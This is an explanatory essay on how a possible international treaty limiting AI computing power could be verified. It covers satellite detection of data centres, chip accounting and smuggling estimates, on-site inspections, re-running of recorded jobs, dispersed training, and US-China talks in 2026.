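No treaty yet limits how much computing power a state may use for AI, but several researchers have proposed one. Under such a treaty, states would declare their large data centres, and other governments or an inspectorate would look for undeclared ones. The searchers would have one advantage over the analysts who looked for weapons plants in Iraq, because a large AI data centre needs conspicuous equipment outside the building.

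Researchers often measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Newer chips can count for more than one, such as Google's TPUv7, which counts for about 2.3.

### What a large site exposes

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public map of the largest AI data centres. It treats buildings as one data centre if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator and stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometres. Its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They then study commercial satellite photographs, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity.

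Observers have their first chance to find an undeclared site during its construction. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build and bring into operation. A satellite can photograph a site many times in that period, but the Soviets worked on the Krasnoyarsk radar for at least two years before American analysts noticed it.

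Cooling equipment is usually the best clue to what a finished building contains. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the machinery that removes it sits outside or on the roof. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that a building at a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, because the structure was complete and a satellite image showed coloured streaks over some of the cooling-tower fans. The streaks meant the fans were turning, which shows that something inside needs cooling, but not what the computers are doing.

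A computing site's power supply can also reveal it. Some data centres generate their own electricity, and Cleanview, a data company that studied these projects, found that their air-quality permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases omit. If a site uses the public grid, the electricity company's records would show a high load that hardly changes between day and night, but an observer needs the company's cooperation to see them.

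Much of this evidence exists only because governments and companies publish it. In a note on AI infrastructure, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Public maps are therefore likely to be least complete for countries that disclose little, which are the countries a treaty partner would especially want mapped.

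People who work at a site can reveal activities that photographs don't show. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They think states could set these up with relatively little preparation, but are unsure how well the methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They regard satellite images as a supplement. That ranking fits the Soviet biological weapons programme, where satellites had photographed the buildings for years before a defector explained what some of them were for.

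Other sensors are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country, because someone first has to know where to put them. Instruments near a building can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibration from fans and compressors, and seismic sensors may detect underground activity hidden from cameras. Internet traffic is less useful, because the heavy exchange of data between chips during training stays on the site's internal network.

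### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how these signatures weaken as a site gets smaller. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to humanity's survival. They compare the cooling equipment of three sizes of data centre with what ordinary American commercial buildings have:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
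|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers next to such a small building looks odd. The chillers at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would look normal at a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container.

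The percentages support the top and bottom rows better than the middle one. Central chillers and cooling towers on smaller buildings are equally rare, at 3 percent, so rarity alone can't explain why only one would stand out. The argument depends more on the form of the equipment, because a data centre's towers stand in large arrays on the ground, while a smaller commercial building usually has a compact unit on the roof.

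Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities.

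The result for large sites may also be too encouraging, because recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding one in a whole country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. Epoch says that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. The classifier worked perfectly at a tenth of that capacity, and most owners of these smaller sites presumably aren't trying to hide anything.

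Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can fully rule out that a state has hidden a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger would be difficult to conceal. They say that they have not investigated this part of the problem enough and are very uncertain, so the range is better read as a warning against overconfidence than as a measured limit.

### Better chips make the same capacity smaller

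The rule that 10 MW supports 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from the H100 itself, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Other chips do more or less work with the same power. Two of Epoch AI's entries, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, show how much this matters. The last column divides each site's power by its capacity to find what 10,000 H100-equivalents would need there:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Power per 10,000 H100-equivalents |
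|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 21 MW |
| Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 12 MW |
| Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 4 MW |

A satellite that can recognise any site above 10 MW would find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents with Horinger's mix of chips, but might miss one with the mix that Epoch expects at Omaha in 2028. If an agreement sets its limit in computing capacity, satellites will become less able to detect violations as chips become more efficient. For now, sites with less efficient chips are easier for inspectors to find.

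### False alarms

Koopmanschap and Barten report how many real data centres Clymer's program missed, but not how often it wrongly identified something else as one. This false-positive rate matters a great deal when a search covers thousands of ordinary sites and perhaps one undeclared data centre.

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Suppose that a test for undeclared AI sites wrongly flags 1 percent of other data centres, a rate chosen only for illustration. Using the higher estimates, the test would produce about 13 false alarms among sites above 10 MW and about 300 among all those above 0.1 MW.

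Suppose that one of the 1,325 larger sites is an undeclared computing site and that the test has a 90 percent chance of flagging it. On average the test will flag 0.9 undeclared sites and 13 others by mistake, so a flagged site has only about a 6 percent chance of being the undeclared one. If the test were applied to 30,000 sites, that chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. An inspector with a right to visit could check 13 sites fairly easily, but a government that had to accuse another state based on the flag alone would usually be wrong.

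If inspectors visit only sites that also fail a second, independent test with the same error rates, they can expect 0.13 false alarms among the larger sites and 3 among the 30,000, but the chance of flagging the undeclared site falls from 90 to 81 percent. Tests based on satellite images and electricity records may be nearly independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power.

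But other customers can look like undeclared computing sites in electricity records too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. A search for sites as small as 0.1 MW would also have to rule out mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States has millions of these. A 1 percent error rate would produce at least 10,000 false alarms for every million customers.

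The 2023 counts are also out of date, and Pilz and Heim thought even then that the figure for larger sites was probably too low, because it missed Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* describes a commercial database that lists more than 13,000 facilities in 130 countries, with data up to the first quarter of 2026. A 1 percent error rate across that many facilities would produce about 130 false alarms. The total covers every kind of data centre and isn't broken down by power, so it can't replace the 2023 estimates. The number of sites above 10 MW has almost certainly grown since then, and if it has tripled, the same error rate would produce about 40 false alarms instead of 13.

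### Counting the chips

Monitors can also start by counting chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales figures give a rough idea of how many exist. If inspectors know how many were produced and can account for most of them, the remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million AI chips and attributed 15.7 million to particular owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, and guess that it could leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

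It is a reasonable guess, though. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the unlisted owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. The largest of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it would hold about a quarter of the 3.4 million, and no one considers it hidden. Most of the remainder probably belongs to owners Epoch hasn't counted separately.

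If the account is right and a million chips are missing, no hidden cluster can contain more than a million. The account can't show whether they are all in one place, spread among a hundred sites or sitting in warehouses. The limit is also loose, because a million chips could nearly fill a second Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

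The limit is more useful when combined with satellite imagery. A site that large would be very hard to miss from above. If satellites could rule out every hidden site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, the missing million would have to be spread across at least a hundred sites. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, through a whistleblower for example, the chance that all hundred stayed secret would be less than 1 percent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, but many small sites still give inspectors more chances than one large site would. This calculation doesn't address whether scattered sites could train a powerful model together.

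### How good are the accounts?

The ownership figures are estimates, and nobody has checked them against a register of individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts with the chip makers' revenue. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch then adjusts these shares to fit other evidence. For 2025, for instance, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11 to 13 percent because Meta's overall investment had risen so fast. A change of two percentage points is 200,000 chips in every ten million, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 chips each.

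Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the researchers found they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten hope to reach. A small percentage error in either of two large estimates can be a large part of the difference between them.

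The correction also suggests that the 20.2 million "chips" are H100-equivalents, since 5 percent of that total is about a million. If so, the number of physical chips is different, and inspectors would need to convert between the two before counting chips in a building.

Researchers can name the owners of much of the world's AI computing capacity because five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of it, according to Epoch AI. But the large sites on Epoch's map held only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. An inspector who insisted on a known location for every chip would therefore start with about 17 million to find, rather than 4.5 million. Most are presumably in ordinary cloud data centres, and their owners could declare them under an agreement. Until someone visits and counts them, though, the lower figure depends on trusting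 the owners.

Timing causes further gaps. Epoch mostly counts a chip when its maker records the revenue, which may be when the chip reaches a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before it runs in a data centre. Inspectors who ignored this delay would mistake chips in transit for missing ones.

### Chips that left the account

Smuggling into China provides some evidence of how chips go missing. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

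The researchers built one estimate from alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. In the larger, the US Justice Department indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware to a company that was sending it to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but elsewhere it alleges that most of the servers went there. No court has yet confirmed these accusations. A plea deal in a much smaller case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

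In the second large case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing import records with a physical count can therefore expose a discrepancy, here about 50,000 chips, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch's model allows that none of them may have gone to China.

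As with treaty evasion, nobody knows how many smuggling cases have gone unnoticed, so the researchers had to guess what share comes to light to estimate a total from the known cases. They used a middle value of 25 percent and a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two ends of that range would give totals that differ by a factor of eight.

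Evidence from the Chinese market provides a partial check on the estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents from the diversion cases. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch's own market estimate, based on the number of sellers and how much each sells, has a middle value of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Its rough agreement with the diversion estimate is encouraging, but the two are not fully independent because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

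Mismatched customs records are another clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling.

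None of this evidence reveals a hidden data centre. Many of the reported sales involved only dozens or hundreds of chips, and selling the controlled chips inside China isn't illegal, so buyers there had less reason to hide them from their own government. Export controls also never required anyone to track every chip. The smuggling figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting how well a treaty with a register would work, though they are more useful for judging the records it would start with.

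### Following new chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain rather than on detecting secret data centres. They expect small sites to be hard to find, and they note that only a few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, while three firms make the high-speed memory and ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips at these factories and follow each one to a declared site.

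If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards. The size of that search depends on when tracking starts. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten hope to reach worldwide. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of that quarter's shipments, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be missing.

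An agreement might also have to lower its limits on computing power over time, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. A proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, one of those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would already monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of about that size draws roughly as much power as a few households' electric heating, and no satellite could pick it out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail first as limits fall. They still don't think research should concentrate on it, because it may be easier to make progress on tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites.

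## Checking what declared and dispersed computers are doing

Even a complete register of AI chips would show only where they are, and a satellite photograph is unlikely to show whether the computers in a building are running AI. Neither can show whether chips are being used for training or inference. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. An agreement might forbid large training runs but allow ordinary inference, even though both can take place in the same building on the same chips.

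Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the operator's declared work produce the listed models and outputs? Do those models comply with the agreed rules? Does the declared work account for everything the known sites could have done? Does anyone have hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips? Satellites help mainly with the last question. The others require access to the sites, their records or their staff.

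### Checks at declared sites

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states agreed to them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips stayed there.

A chip's location can also be checked remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres, and servers in several places can narrow the area down. States may prefer this to a visit because it can reveal only a chip's general location. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the result.

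A chip can be where it should be and still serve someone the rules exclude, because customers can rent computing power in another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that could support American export controls within about a year, and it treats a chip's location, user and use as separate problems. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

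Inspectors could ask the operator to record every job, then rerun parts of some jobs picked at random to see whether the results match. If 1 percent of the records are false and rerunning always exposes a false one, inspectors who check 300 records have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample can stay the same size even if the site has millions of records.

But a sample can't include a job that the operator never recorded, so inspectors would also compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the time. Researchers call this compute accounting. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, and inspectors can verify 95 percent of those hours. The other 360,000 chip-hours may be idle time or failed jobs. But if each chip can do 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that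 in practice, the missing hours would also be enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations of training, half the limit in a draft agreement of November 2025.

Re-running a job also requires its code and data, which may be among a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak these secrets, but call this "a tall order". Even without cheating, two runs of the same job can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to know how much difference to allow.

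Some proposed checks use devices attached to the computers. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips, and power meters would help estimate how much work the chips had done. Operators could add some of these devices to chips they already own. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a device that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later check the operator's records against it. The device was still a design in June 2026, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

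Scher and Thiergart also favour the simpler measure of limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, while a chatbot's answers are only text. For example, 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else could still serve customers, but they couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. The ABM Treaty's rule on the position and direction of radars was similarly easy to check from outside.

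Inspectors can also learn from the people who work at the sites. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could help with all four of Baker and colleagues' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure. Biopreparat kept its civilian cover for more than a decade, which supports the more cautious view. An employee who reports a violation by his own government also needs protection from that government, which is hard for foreigners to provide.

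Inspections and reports from staff are the closest to being ready:

| Check | What it could show | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Permission to enter |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Safe ways to report, and evidence of how well they work |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Better protection against tampering |
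| Records and re-running | Whether declared work is genuine | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps and power meters | Whether the records explain the chips' activity | Suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Security features inside chips | What work a chip has done | Designs that can resist a state, and perhaps new chips |

Some versions of the security features in the last row are already common because they protect ordinary customers. But Baker and colleagues warn that until the technology improves substantially, states could probably evade checks that rely on chips or attached devices. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought one kind of secure processor for existing chips could be designed and tested in less than two years.

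If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, they can ask the operator to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten say this last resort makes monitoring of declared sites workable, because it is much easier to confirm that a computer is off than to find out what it is computing. But a state whose economy depends on those computers would probably resist, so switching them off is better suited to settling an occasional dispute than to making up for a general lack of reliable checks.

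### Training across many sites

In dispersed training, computers at several sites train the same model. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in these methods to let many data centres work as if they were one. They suggest that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run.

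Slow connections between sites can waste computing time, so a company has good reason to build one large data centre if it is free to. Scher and Thiergart expect the largest training runs to stay in a few big sites as long as nobody bans such runs. Under a ban, a violator would have more reason to disperse, so the dispersed training that companies do openly is a poor guide to what a state might attempt in secret.

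Dispersal hinders the search for buildings far more than the tracking of chips. Suppose a state has 50,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. At a single site they would draw about 50 megawatts, and satellites should be able to recognise the cooling equipment. At ten sites of 5,000 they would draw about 5 megawatts each, which is below the level where satellite detection seems reliable. But the ten sites would need just as many chips, or more if slow links waste some of their computing time, so dispersal would not reduce the number missing from a chip register.

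The effect of dispersal on insider reports is less clear. Ten sites probably need more builders, technicians and suppliers than one, so more people could talk. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a small site has fewer staff and a lower public profile. Its technicians also may not know what their computers are contributing to, though the people who coordinate the training would. Dispersal may therefore make insider reports less frequent or less complete, but it doesn't defeat them as it can defeat satellite surveillance.

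### The draft agreement of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute show what an agreement might look like if its drafters took these problems seriously. The institute thinks that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI until it was safe, possibly for decades.

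The draft agreement prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and it requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low enough that the agreement would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the drafters' figures. The drafters chose low limits partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

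Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the same assumptions as before, they would take about eighteen days to do 10²² operations and about five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A single unmonitored group is therefore not much of a threat, but a hundred groups working together without any loss of efficiency could reach the limit in eighteen days, so the agreement could work only if the coalition knew where nearly all the chips were.

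The coalition's intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips by combining supply records, compulsory reports, power-use data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits that one party can demand to a place it suspects). Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The drafters hope that secure features in chips will later reduce the need for visits.

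The draft also supports independent compliance checks by the United States and China, so neither would have to rely entirely on a joint inspectorate. The ABM Treaty similarly protected each side's use of its own national technical means. In 1972, the two sides could use those means to count most of what the treaty limited. Neither the United States nor China could count operations inside a computer by satellite, so their independent checks would have to depend much more on agents, intercepts and access to records.

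The ban on certain research may be the hardest part to verify, because a few people could work on a better training method without a special building. The drafters would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores ways to monitor such bans, acknowledges that research on verification could also help people evade it. The KH-11 satellite's manual created the same problem, but secrecy is a less attractive solution here because both sides have to examine an inspection device before they can trust it.

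Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The American and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, but they don't seem to have taken up verification. In late September 2026 they agreed to hold what the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither measure includes any means of verification or enforcement. It compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow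 set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Before the November talks, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the warning channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November.

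Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that used AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this pledge. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

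Even the warning channel requires information that the governments don't yet have. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The Chinese government has more authority over companies, but several agencies share the job of supervising them. An agreement on computing would require much more of both governments, since each would have to vouch for work inside private data centres.

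Researchers outside these talks are studying the question. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### How well the military comparison holds

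The armies in the best-documented deceptions had to hide their preparations for weeks or months. A large computing project takes years to build and needs many workers and chips that very few manufacturers make. These requirements mostly help observers find computing capacity rather than its misuse. On the same assumptions as before, 5,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about six days. A state that already had a legal data centre could break the rule there faster than an army could prepare an offensive, and nothing outside the building would need to change. Inspectors would therefore need continuous checks or records they could examine afterwards.

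Large numbers of insiders also give less protection than one might expect, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A computing project would be harder to hide than the Soviet laboratories in one respect, because inspectors could compare its chips with the manufacturers' records, while bacteria could not be counted this way.

Software has no visible form, whereas even a tank hidden under a net leaves tracks. A trained model is a set of numbers that its owner can copy, so inspectors who find the computers that produced it may still miss copies. A state could also build a fake data centre to exaggerate its strength, as the Soviets exaggerated the size of their bomber force, but it would gain little if inspectors could go in and count the chips.

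Secrecy is also a weaker sign of guilt in business than it was at a missile base. Suppose that one site in ten hides a violation and that nine in ten of those sites refuse visitors. If only one innocent site in ten refuses, a site that refuses has a 50 percent chance of hiding a violation. If eight innocent sites in ten refuse, to protect their designs from competitors, the chance is only 11 percent. An agreement could make refusal more informative by giving inspectors a right to enter and keeping what they see confidential, so that innocent companies would have less reason to refuse.

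Cover stories also differ. The story that Soviet soldiers bound for Cuba were going to the Arctic was false, but a data centre's claim that it serves hospitals and banks may well be true. Cankaya and colleagues note that computing has more mixed uses than nuclear material. Anthrax research is a closer comparison than missiles because its legality also depended on its purpose. That precedent is discouraging, although the parties to the biological weapons convention had nothing like the methods researchers now propose, such as keeping records of computing jobs and re-running them.

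Optimists can point out that an agreement could provide a right to inspect, whereas an army's enemy had no right to inspect its camps. Scher and Thiergart think access can often make up for missing technology, and that with enough political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers of checks missed half of all violations, but the layers were fully independent, a violation would get past all six less than 2 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues also argue that severe threats can lead rivals to cooperate quickly, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. AI companies may also want better checks. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter that argues for such checks, amodo reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government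 in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of AI.

Pessimists can reply that the three layers closest to being ready all rely on people, and could fail together if the few who knew about a violation stayed loyal. The American and Chinese governments also distrust each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites critics who say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling about arms control. The United States has dissembled too, for example by spreading false stories about its biological weapons after 1969. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's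 *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows.

The pessimists have the better case about an agreement signed now with limits as low as those in the November 2025 draft. Such an agreement would depend on finding very small groups of chips, and most of the tools for monitoring their use are unfinished. The optimists have the better case about a limit on the largest training runs, with inspectors at declared sites and a register of chips, because a violation would require thousands of chips that someone had made, sold and installed. The governments could start the register before they agreed on any limit, which would reduce the number of unregistered chips that inspectors may later have to find.
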